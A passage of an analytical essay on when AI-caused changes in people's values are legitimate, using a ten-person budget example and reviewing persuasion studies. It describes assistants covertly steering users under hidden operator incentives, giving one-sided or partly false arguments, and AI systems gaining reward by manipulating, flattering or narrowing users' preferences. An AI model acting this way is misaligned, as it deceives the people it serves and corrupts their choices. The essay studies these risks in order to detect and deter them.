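People's agreement with a related statement moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. This average overstates the steering because it counts movement in either direction and includes conversations with no hidden incentive. People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of steering. Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations with existing methods for detecting manipulation, and eight of the nine scores had no significant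 correlation with how far people moved. An investigator who searches a principal's transcripts for tricks may therefore learn little about how much the assistant influenced her.

At the end, the researchers revealed the incentive and asked participants whether it was morally wrong. They didn't ask participants to rate the statement again, which would have shown whether the new belief persisted once participants knew about the incentive.

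### From opinions to values

None of these experiments measured which cause someone would support if a pound did equal good in either, which is what is at stake among the ten principals.

| Experiments | What they measured | Bearing on changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, against conspiracy theories | Factual beliefs | Slight, since evidence can refute a theory but not a concern for forests |
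| Costello and colleagues, for conspiracy theories | Factual beliefs that people were unsure about | Slight, though they show how badly people can judge arguments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy attitudes | Moderate, since an attitude can change while the values behind it stay the same |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Policy attitudes, choices of investments and supplements, and small commitments | Moderate for policy, slight for the rest |
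| Shen and colleagues | Everyday beliefs, some of them partly about values | Moderate, but with no later follow-up |

The chatbot experiment on moral ratings by Teng and colleagues comes closer to values, but it was far smaller. There are reasons to expect some carry-over from policy attitudes to values. People often come to care about things after facts draw their attention to them, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift in policy attitudes remained after a month. But someone who has campaigned for forests for thirty years may be much harder to move than someone rating a policy she has hardly thought about.

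### Three versions of the open argument

Suppose the operator of the AI secretly wants housing to win when the woman asks for both sides. Her conversation could go three ways.

- Balanced: the assistant gives the best case for each cause, and everything it tells her is true.
- One-sided: everything is still true, but the assistant leaves out the strongest points for forests and presents its answer as complete.
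- Partly false: the assistant makes a persuasive case for housing in which some of the figures are wrong.

The table gives each theory's verdict on whether the operator has manipulated her.

| Theory | Balanced | One-sided | Partly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing of reason | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and others) | No | Yes | Yes, if she couldn't easily find out |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes, if he meant to mislead her | Yes, if he meant to mislead her |
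| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes, unless he thinks the missing points irrelevant | Yes, if he knew the figures were wrong |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Only if he would have used anything that worked | Yes, if he chose the points only for their effect | Yes, if he didn't care whether they were true |
| Disrespect for deliberative choice (Sunstein) | No | Probably | Yes, if he lied |
| Pressure | No | No | No |

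The balanced version is the easy case, provided we can define balance. Giving each side 25 points isn't enough, because one side's points may be much better, and fact-checking can't settle how much a wild forest is worth compared with a warm flat. A workable standard might be that forest supporters and housing supporters each find the assistant's statement of their case as good as their own. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, bar persuaders from appealing to reasons they don't accept. This strict view would rule out even the balanced conversation. It makes sense for politicians, but anyone who sets out two opposing cases has to present reasons they don't accept.

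The one-sided version steers her covertly, even though every sentence in it is true. What is wrong with it is mostly how it is labelled. If she had asked for the strongest case for housing and got it, she would be like a juror listening to one barrister, knowing that there is another side and expecting to hear it. The operator would then not have manipulated her, according to the theories that define manipulation as hidden influence or as trickery.

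A label may not protect her much in practice, though. Warning people that an AI wanted to change their minds did little to reduce its influence when it argued against conspiracy theories, and warnings did nothing to reduce the influence of a slanted writing assistant in experiments. The arguments were largely sound in the first case, but all favoured one side in the second. Knowing that a persuader has an aim doesn't tell people whether the persuader is right.

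In the partly false version, how far the theories agree depends on what the operator knew. If he ordered the lies, he is at fault on most of the theories. But Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that he could ask only for plenty of facts and get some false ones he never wanted. On Renzo's and Noggle's accounts, he then wouldn't have manipulated her with the false figures, though on Klenk's he might have, through carelessness. The two remaining forest supporters lose the same share of the budget either way, so they have more reason to ask whether her new value depends on the figures than to ask what he intended.

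### When the facts are corrected

Suppose the assistant told her that 2,000 families in the town were living in cars, but the true number is 200. Someone tells her about the error.

If she goes straight back to supporting forests, her vote for housing depended on the figure, and the change was probably one of belief.

She might say instead that 200 families in cars is bad enough. Her value should then stand, because although the false figure got her attention, what she cares about now is real and she can explain why it matters to her. She is like the cinema-goers who find their own reasons for wanting ice cream. Many people have found a lifelong cause through a newspaper story that turned out to be exaggerated, and their commitment is still their own.

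The difficult case is when she still puts housing first but can't explain why without relying on the figure of 2,000 families. This alone shouldn't disqualify her, but it suggests that the figure still influences her even though she no longer believes it, and that she should hear more before anyone relies on her answer.

Correction worked well for the factual beliefs that Costello and colleagues studied, even in one extreme case. A participant began 49 per cent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. In the study's fourth experiment, follow-up corrections reversed the effect of misleading arguments but preserved the effect of arguments against conspiracy theories. A test of legitimacy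 should work this way, removing the changes in belief that depend on falsehoods and leaving the rest. Nobody has yet shown that correction works as well for values.

Correction can do nothing about the one-sided version, where every claim is true. There the remedy is to supply what the assistant left out.

### Tests that could settle the disagreement

The two views predict different outcomes when someone persuaded by an assistant hears the best opposing case. If she was responding to reasons, her final view should depend on what she has heard, and not much on which side she heard first. If the assistant can capture her judgement by choosing which reasons she hears, the order should still affect her view after she has heard both sides.

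Researchers could test this with true arguments only. One group would hear the best case for housing from an AI and, a week later, the best case for forests. Another group would hear the same two cases in the opposite order. A month after that, everyone would divide the same imaginary budget as in the disclosure experiment. Let H be the average housing share in the group that heard about housing first, and F the average in the other group. If H and F are about equal, the order made no difference on average and the first view looks right. If H is 58 and F is 46, then 12 points of the budget depend on who got to people first, which is no reason to prefer either cause. (A gap in the other direction would be just as damaging, since it would reward whoever spoke last.)

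A companion experiment could test whether increasing the number of arguments by itself changes people's views. One group would read five strong facts about housing, and another would read the same five facts split up and reworded as 25 claims. If the second group's views changed more, the difference would come from the number of claims, because both groups would have the same information.

The opposing case also has to be presented as persuasively as the original one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people. If housing's advocates have the better-trained assistant, they may win more converts even when both sides have equally good reasons. The forest supporters should therefore choose who makes their case and have access to a model as persuasive as the one that argued for housing.

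Deliberative polls offer another benchmark, for a whole population of users. In these polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and researchers record how their opinions change. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared four such polls with conversations in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six AI models. The study again measured policy attitudes. On average, the conversations and the polls tended to move opinion in the same direction. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the conversations didn't narrow it.

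The principals could use this method to monitor their assistants. If users of one assistant drifted towards housing while people who deliberated together did not, the principals would have good reason to look at that assistant's instructions, though the difference wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll does, and that a match in direction doesn't show that people changed their minds in the same way.

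For a single principal, disclosing the influence and asking again after a break is enough if someone also corrects any false claims and a model as good as the operator's makes the case for forests. If she still prefers housing, she has weighed the reasons on both sides, which is all the first view requires.

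## What should an illegitimate change do to the weights?

Suppose all ten principals agree that an operator steered the man with the rigged assistant, and that his change of values was illegitimate. They still have to decide what to do with his tenth of the weight. They can count it toward housing, which he wants now, toward forests, which he used to want, or toward nothing, and each choice divides the budget differently.

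### The same ten people, counted six ways

Forests got 60 per cent of the money before anyone changed sides. If the principals count all four conversions, forests get 20 per cent.

One remedy is to revert a change by counting the principal as still holding their last undisputed value. Reverting only the concealed steering leaves three principals for forests and seven for housing, so forests get 30 per cent. Also reverting the change in the woman whose options shrank raises that share to 40 per cent.

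They could instead remove both of those principals' seats. That leaves two forest supporters and six housing supporters, so forests get two eighths of the money, or 25 per cent. Under the Nash rule, removing someone has exactly the same effect as counting her as equally happy with any division of the money, and neither of these two people is. Removal is therefore not neutral, even though the disputed votes go to neither side. It also denies a say to the people whom the influence may have wronged. And the operator still gains when he is caught. If he steers one of the original six forest supporters and the others respond by removing that person's seat, five forest supporters and four housing supporters remain, and the forest share falls from 60 to 55.6 per cent.

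A graded rule gives each new value partial credit and leaves the rest of that person's tenth with the old value. Suppose the credits are 1 for open argument, 0 for concealed steering, 0.5 for shrunken options and 0.25 for delegated judgement. Forests then keep the full tenths of their two remaining supporters and of the steered man, half of the woman's tenth and three quarters of the delegating man's, for a total of 4.25 tenths, or 42.5 per cent.

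These credits are only illustrative. No theory of autonomy implies 0.25 for delegated judgement rather than 0.4, and every 0.1 of credit moves one per cent of the budget. A credit of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the change was half legitimate, which makes sense if autonomy comes in degrees, as Enoch thinks, or that there is an even chance the change was entirely legitimate. In the second case, further investigation should push the credit towards 0 or 1.

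| Rule | Forest share | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count every change | 20% | The operator keeps what he gained by deceit |
| Remove the two disputed seats | 25% | It silences two people, one of whom an operator deceived |
| Revert concealed steering | 30% | It spends the man's tenth on a cause he no longer supports |
| Revert shrunken options too | 40% | It overrides a woman whom perhaps nobody meant to influence |
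| Graded credits | 42.5% | The credits are arbitrary |
| Revert all four | 60% | Honest argument counts for nothing |

The graded rule is harsher on the converts than it looks. It gives forests more weight than fully reverting the two most suspect changes would, because it removes three quarters of the delegating man's support for housing even though he passes most of the tests.

Reverting a change is easier to defend if it is temporary. While someone investigates, the AI could spend 20 per cent of the money on forests and 60 per cent on housing, which nobody disputes, and hold back the other 20 per cent. Once the two principals know what happened and have had time away from their assistants, their answers would count in full. Forests would end up with 20 per cent if both still preferred housing and 40 per cent if both changed back. When spending can't wait, because a forest is about to be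 felled or a family is sleeping in a car, the last undisputed value seems the better guide. Otherwise an operator could redirect the money with a conversion that lasted only until it was spent.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Most of these rules have counterparts in Carroll and colleagues' comparison of ways to define alignment when preferences change. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making that consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an AI can take, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a fixed reward function that scores the results. They add the person's cognitive state, which is everything that affects how she would score what the AI does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state. The same action can then have several scores, and the mathematics doesn't determine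 which one the AI should maximise.

Bob has two cognitive states. He hates conspiracy videos at first, but likes them once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the AI shows him three videos and the first one converts him. Count doing nothing as zero. By his original standards each video is worth −100, for a total of −300. By his later standards each is worth +100, for a total of +300. If we instead add up the ratings he gives at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100, or +100. Whether showing him the videos is better than doing nothing therefore depends on which ratings we count.

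| Objective | Whose standards count | Should the AI convert Bob? | Matching rule for weights | Forest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | No | Freeze the weights | 60% |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Yes | Accept every result | 20% |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the AI | No, if he would have stayed the same | Count only changes that would have happened anyway | Depends on a guess |
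| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every version of Bob | No | Act only if every version of each person prefers it to inaction | Depends on what inaction means |

Carroll and colleagues built the model for one person, though they suggest extending it to groups whose combined preferences change.

Initial reward corresponds to freezing the weights. It protects Bob only if the AI learns what he wants before he sees the conspiracy videos. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI will keep showing him the videos, and if he later stops believing the theories by chance, it will try to convert him back. Freezing the weights at 60 per cent would similarly preserve the effects of anything that had influenced the principals before they made the bargain.

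Freezing the standard of evaluation also doesn't remove the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and if he becomes a poet he will hate it. An AI that serves only his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

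Updating the target at intervals may not help either. If an AI has changed someone between two updates, she will sincerely ask it to carry on. The ten principals would have this problem if they simply took a new vote every year, because each vote would reflect how successfully the AI had steered them the year before.

Final reward is based on whatever values people end up with. One argument for it is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But Carroll and colleagues call it "carte blanche" for influence, because it gives no weight to what people thought before they changed. Under this objective, the AI gets more reward for converting Bob even if it interacts with him only once. They compare it to the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model can increase its reward by flattering the people who judge its answers or hiding information from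 them.

To apply the natural-shifts objective to the ten principals, we would need the probability that each convert would have changed sides without the AI. Suppose these probabilities are 50 per cent for the woman who heard open argument, 5 per cent for the steered man, 5 per cent for the woman whose options shrank and 15 per cent for the man who delegated. On average, 0.75 of them would have changed sides without the AI, so forests would get 5.25 tenths of the budget, or 52.5 per cent.

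These figures are guesses. The rule also halves the weight given to the change in the woman who heard open argument, just because she found the argument through an AI. If nobody else would have told her about the families living in cars, the rule would give no weight to the best thing her assistant did for her. In a comment on Ammann's essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, one of the researchers who proposed this baseline argues that the baseline at least limits how bad an AI's effects can be. That may be true in Bob's case, but the limit can fail in the poet's, because an AI that serves the ambition he would have had anyway still has a reason to make him miserable.

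Unambiguous desirability permits a policy only if every version of the person rates its result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one that no other policy beats by every standard. The videos fail by Bob's original standards, so the AI does nothing. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes and that the rule would often recommend it. The objection is slightly unfair, because Carroll and colleagues choose inaction only when nothing better passes, though they accept that it may often be the only option left.

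A shared budget creates a further difficulty, because the rule's result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing means keeping the agreed split, every reduction in the forest share makes some version of some principal worse off, so forests stay at 60 per cent. If it means leaving the money unspent, everyone gets a payoff of zero from doing nothing and at least zero from any split, so every split passes, including one that gives forests nothing. The principals would have to choose between these two meanings before they could use the rule, since the first forbids all reweighting and the second permits all of it.

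### What freezing would cost

So far, freezing the weights looks like the safer mistake. If the weights never change, nobody has a reason to convert anyone for the sake of the budget, and the two remaining forest supporters are completely protected. But freezing also ignores some changes that are among the best things that can happen to a person.

Ammann argues against preventing legitimate change partly on political grounds. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up new pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian, even if it left their existing values alone. Ammann also adapts John Stuart Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they have good reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

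Few people can state their deepest values with any confidence. A forest supporter may discover through housing that she cared all along about having somewhere quiet to live. So even if our deepest values are by definition the ones we don't want to lose, an AI that tries to preserve them may do harm by preserving the wrong ones.

Writing values down is also dangerous. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of how people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. Once a school relies on grade averages, students and teachers pay less attention to things that grades don't capture, such as curiosity, and become worse at noticing what they have lost. Ammann expects AI to make this worse. A person who screens job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI that applies the firm's existing criteria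 will reject the candidate, and the firm won't discover its mistake.

A negotiated target is a written measure of this kind. If the AI's list has only two causes, a principal who comes to care about flood defences has no way to say so. A frozen target would make that permanent, but even a target that changes every year could discourage people from thinking of causes outside the list.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to explore what happens when assistants hold people to their past values. Each simulated person has an assistant with its own picture of her values. At every step, three things happen. She moves towards the values that suit her current circumstances, at a rate w. Her assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, with strength α. The assistant also updates its picture to match her, at a rate λ.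 If circumstances change steadily, she ends up this many steps behind them:

(α + λ)/(λw).

With the default settings in the simulations, w is 0.05 and the other two are 0.1, so she is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, she would be 20 steps behind. If the assistant updated its picture at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.1, she would be 120 steps behind, and the delay grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

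Sudden changes can be worse. After a very large shock, a simulated population with weak assistants recovered quickly, while one with strong assistants stayed stuck. People in the stuck population kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

They also consider institutions that follow public opinion. They use the term double stagnation for when outdated assistants slow changes in people's values, and those values in turn slow changes in institutions. With the default settings and institutions responding to people at a rate of 0.05, society changes at one third of the speed that outside events alone would produce, or one half without the assistants' pull.

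Much of what the model shows follows from its assumptions. Its assistants only pull people back toward their earlier values, and nobody uses them to win votes, so it measures the harm of freezing values but not the harm of rewarding manipulation. It also assumes that each situation has a best set of values. The proposed remedy depends on this assumption, because it weakens the assistant's pull when a person's values are far from the ones that suit her circumstances. The AI would need to know which values those are, and the ten principals can't agree whether their town needs forests or houses. Updating the assistant's picture of her values faster doesn't require that knowledge, but the assistant would then follow someone who was steered into new values as quickly as someone who came to them honestly.

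Some evidence from real people suggests that records of their values go out of date. Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients and trained simple AI models to predict each participant's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and ways of deciding both shifted than for people whose answers and ways of deciding both stayed stable. For the unstable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate on later sessions, even though the study lasted no more than about two weeks.

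But following every new answer would be a mistake too. Suppose each of the ten principals had a one-in-ten chance of giving the opposite answer on any given day. On average one of them would, which is enough to move ten per cent of the budget even though nobody's values had changed. If each principal answered on three separate days and the AI counted the majority answer, the chance of error would fall to 2.8 per cent per person, as long as the slips were independent. Settled principals would probably waver less than people choosing between kidney patients did, because those choices were harder and less familiar than one between two causes people have argued about for years.

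Treating wavering as a sign of manipulation would be unfair. In the kidney study, people who took more considerations into account were less consistent, and people who thought for longer were too, though to a smaller extent. A rule that froze the vote of anyone who wavered would often freeze the votes of the most careful people.

### What a convert is worth

Every forest supporter who changes sides gives housing another ten percentage points of the budget. If the principals revert tainted changes with probability q, someone who manipulates a principal can expect to gain

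10(1 − q)

percentage points. With no enforcement he gains ten points, with an even chance of reversion five, and with a 90 per cent chance one.

The gain never falls below zero. If the worst outcome is that the man's tenth goes back to forests, the operator loses only the resources he spent on the attempt, and AI reduces how much he needs. Delay helps a little more. If the principals wait a month before reweighting, and only two in five steered conversions last that long, the expected gain falls to 4(1 − q). But it is still positive, and the operator has a reason to look for methods whose effects last.

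Deterrence therefore needs a penalty. Suppose the budget is £1 million, so each conversion is worth £100,000 to housing. If q is the probability that the principals catch a manipulation, the expected gain is negative only when the fine exceeds £100,000 × (1 − q)/q. If they catch one manipulation in four, the fine must exceed £300,000.

The operator, not the housing fund, should pay the fine, as Renzo's account of who owes what to whom would suggest. The four original housing supporters may have known nothing about the secret instruction. If their cause lost money whenever someone manipulated a principal in its favour, a forest supporter could take money from housing by rigging an assistant to favour it and making sure an inspector found the instruction.

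Enforcement also affects honest persuaders. If the principals mistakenly revert legitimate changes with probability r, an honest persuader can expect to gain 10(1 − r) points per convert, which is 10(q − r) more than a manipulator. If the principals revert everything, q and r are both 1 and neither gains anything. If they revert changes at random, q and r are equal and both gain the same amount. Strict enforcement therefore gives people a reason to choose open argument only if the principals can tell it apart from manipulation.

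The graded rule does badly here because methods differ in how often they work. Suppose open argument converts one forest supporter in 20, while discouragement, which makes forests seem hopeless, converts one in four. With credits of 1 and 0.5, open argument earns 0.5 points per attempt (10 × 1 × 1/20) and discouragement earns 1.25 (10 × 0.5 × 1/4). A housing campaign that wanted only to win would choose discouragement. To prevent this, the credits would have to reflect how often each method works as well as how legitimate it is, and then they would no longer measure legitimacy.

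An AI can have an incentive to convert people even if no operator does. In the original bargain, the six forest supporters each got a payoff of 0.6 and the four housing supporters each got 0.4, for an average of 0.52. The average would rise to 0.68 after the four conversions, and to 1 if everyone wanted housing. An AI whose developer judged it by the principals' average satisfaction could therefore nearly double its score by getting them to agree, without spending the money any better. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for simple cases in which people have two possible sets of values and the change can't be reversed. A system that maximises ratings as they come in will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and people's long-run ratings after the change would be high enough.

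In the essay on illegitimate change, Ammann suggests that systems that predict what people want will make those people more predictable. For example, an assistant guessing what to order for dinner could improve its record by narrowing its user's tastes to burgers and fries. The researcher who defends the natural-shifts baseline doubts that predictability is the aim. Clickbait can win a click but make someone harder to predict later, and a system that plans ahead will seek whatever earns the highest reward. He adds that the problem would remain even if the firm's interests matched its users' perfectly, because nobody knows how to specify which changes the system may cause. That seems right, and it means fining operators can't solve the whole problem. The developer also has to stop rewarding the AI for agreement that the AI itself produced.

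### Who has to prove it

A principal's new value could count unless someone shows that the change was illegitimate, or it could count only once she has shown that the change was legitimate. Quante's idea of treating people as autonomous by default supports the first rule. Whether that rule leads to fewer mistakes than the second depends on how common manipulation is.

Suppose that when challengers have to prove a change was tainted, they miss half of all tainted changes but wrongly overturn only one honest change in 40. When converts have to prove their change was honest, only one tainted change in ten gets through, but half the honest converts can't prove their case, because few people can document how they came to care about something. These rates are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The table shows the expected number of mistakes in 100 conversions.

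| | Challengers must prove it | Converts must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 100 are tainted | 10 tainted changes counted, 2 honest ones overturned | 2 tainted changes counted, 40 honest ones overturned |
| 80 of the 100 are tainted | 40 tainted changes counted, about 1 honest one overturned | 8 tainted changes counted, 10 honest ones overturned |

Trusting people by default leads to far fewer mistakes if manipulation is fairly rare, but it would be hard to justify if most conversions came from rigged assistants. The principals could start by trusting everyone and agree in advance on what would change that, such as finding secret instructions in several assistants at once. They may also think it worse to overturn an honest change than to count a tainted one, which would further support the default.

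The operator and the developer can prove what happened better than the convert or the challenger can, because the operator has the instructions and the developer knows what it rewarded in training. It makes sense to require them to show that an assistant didn't change people's values illegitimately, since they can do so easily and they chose how to build and run it. If an operator has deleted his instructions, the principals could presume that the instructions were improper and fine him. They shouldn't presume that his users' values were changed illegitimately, or deleting a file would be enough to take away someone's say. Holding those users' tenths back briefly and asking them again would be enough.

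Once the principal knows the facts, her own judgment is final. Christman argues that stating a value in public partly makes it her own, so a principal who says "I know what the assistant did, and I still think housing comes first" is making a commitment as well as reporting what she thinks. Christman still requires some consistency. Someone can be torn between two causes, or change her mind after hearing something new, and still be competent to speak for herself, but not if she supports forests in the morning and housing in the afternoon and won't admit to any conflict. A convert shouldn't have to show much more than this consistency. The requirement doesn't depend on how she came to hold her value, and supporters of forests and housing can meet it equally well.

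In a bargain between rivals, the two remaining forest supporters may object that they never agreed to accept a loss for the sake of other people's self-expression. But they could respond by insisting on the same right for themselves, since either of them will want to speak for herself if she later changes her mind about forests.

### Negotiating standards instead

All these difficulties arise because the shared target depends on how many people hold each value. Tan and colleagues would have the parties negotiate standards for what each AI system should do, because an AI can follow a limited set of rules without working out what everyone wants.

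The ten principals could agree, for example, that each cause always gets at least 30 per cent of the money, and that the AI divides the rest so that the totals match the causes' support as closely as possible. The first three conversions would then still move ten points each, but a fourth would move nothing, because forests would already be at their minimum. This limits what an operator can gain and gives the two remaining forest supporters some security, but it also means that honest persuasion beyond that point can't change how the money is divided.

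They could also agree on standards for their assistants. Tan and colleagues think a good assistant should let a person's values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them, and should leave hard choices to that person. A rule against secret instructions follows from this. It would prevent the steering, so nobody would have to decide what to do about it afterwards. People would have to agree about conduct, which is easier than agreeing about whose values are authentic.

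But standards only postpone the question of weights. The principals will eventually want to renegotiate, and by then eight of them may support housing. If the new agreement reflects their current values, the earlier conversions count after all. If it reflects their old values, the principals are back to freezing. Tan and colleagues suggest that where people haven't reached an agreement, an AI could follow the one they would hypothetically reach. That doesn't help here, because the result depends on whether the people in the imagined negotiation have their old values or their current ones.

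Tan and colleagues also point out that failing to agree may do little harm when an AI system barely affects anyone else, since each party can then use its own system. The principals could divide the money into ten equal funds. Forests would start with six funds and end up with two, as before. But each convert would be moving money that was plainly hers to spend, so it would be much harder for anyone else to object. Dividing the money would be a poor solution if saving a forest costs more than two people can afford.

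### Limiting influence before it happens

*Constructive Alignment* also tries to deal with influence before it changes anyone's vote. It treats alignment as a problem of controlling an AI's effect on how people's preferences develop, and proposes five constraints.

- Inner coherence: the AI shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: she shouldn't reject what happened when she looks back on it at the end.
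- Bounded influence: the AI may shift her preferences only so far, and only so fast, compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI shouldn't increase her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: when the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Several of these apply to the four converts. Epistemic integrity would forbid an assistant from telling the woman the forests were beyond saving when they weren't. Empowerment would count against an assistant that gave the delegating man only verdicts when he hadn't worked out what he valued. Reflective endorsement is weaker, because a thorough enough conversion would satisfy it.

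Bounded influence is the most novel constraint. Suppose researchers ask an assistant's users each month how they would divide an imaginary budget, and compare their answers with those of similar people who don't use it. The gap is 5 points in the first month, 10 in the second and 15 in the third. These gaps add up to 30, so the assistant would exceed a limit of 20 in the third month.

A limit like this measures how much people change, not how the change comes about. An assistant that gives the best case for both sides might exceed it because it is unusually informative, while a manipulative one could stay just below it for years. The result also depends on the baseline against which change is measured. For teaching, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the AI with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. It concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's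 preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. For instance, a strict limit would stop an assistant from helping the obedient wife question her ideal of obedience.

The principals could avoid some of these problems by using the limit to trigger an inspection. If the values of an assistant's users moved further than expected, someone would check the assistant's instructions and training rewards before the next reweighting. An assistant that had changed minds by arguing openly could pass, and its users' votes would count in full.
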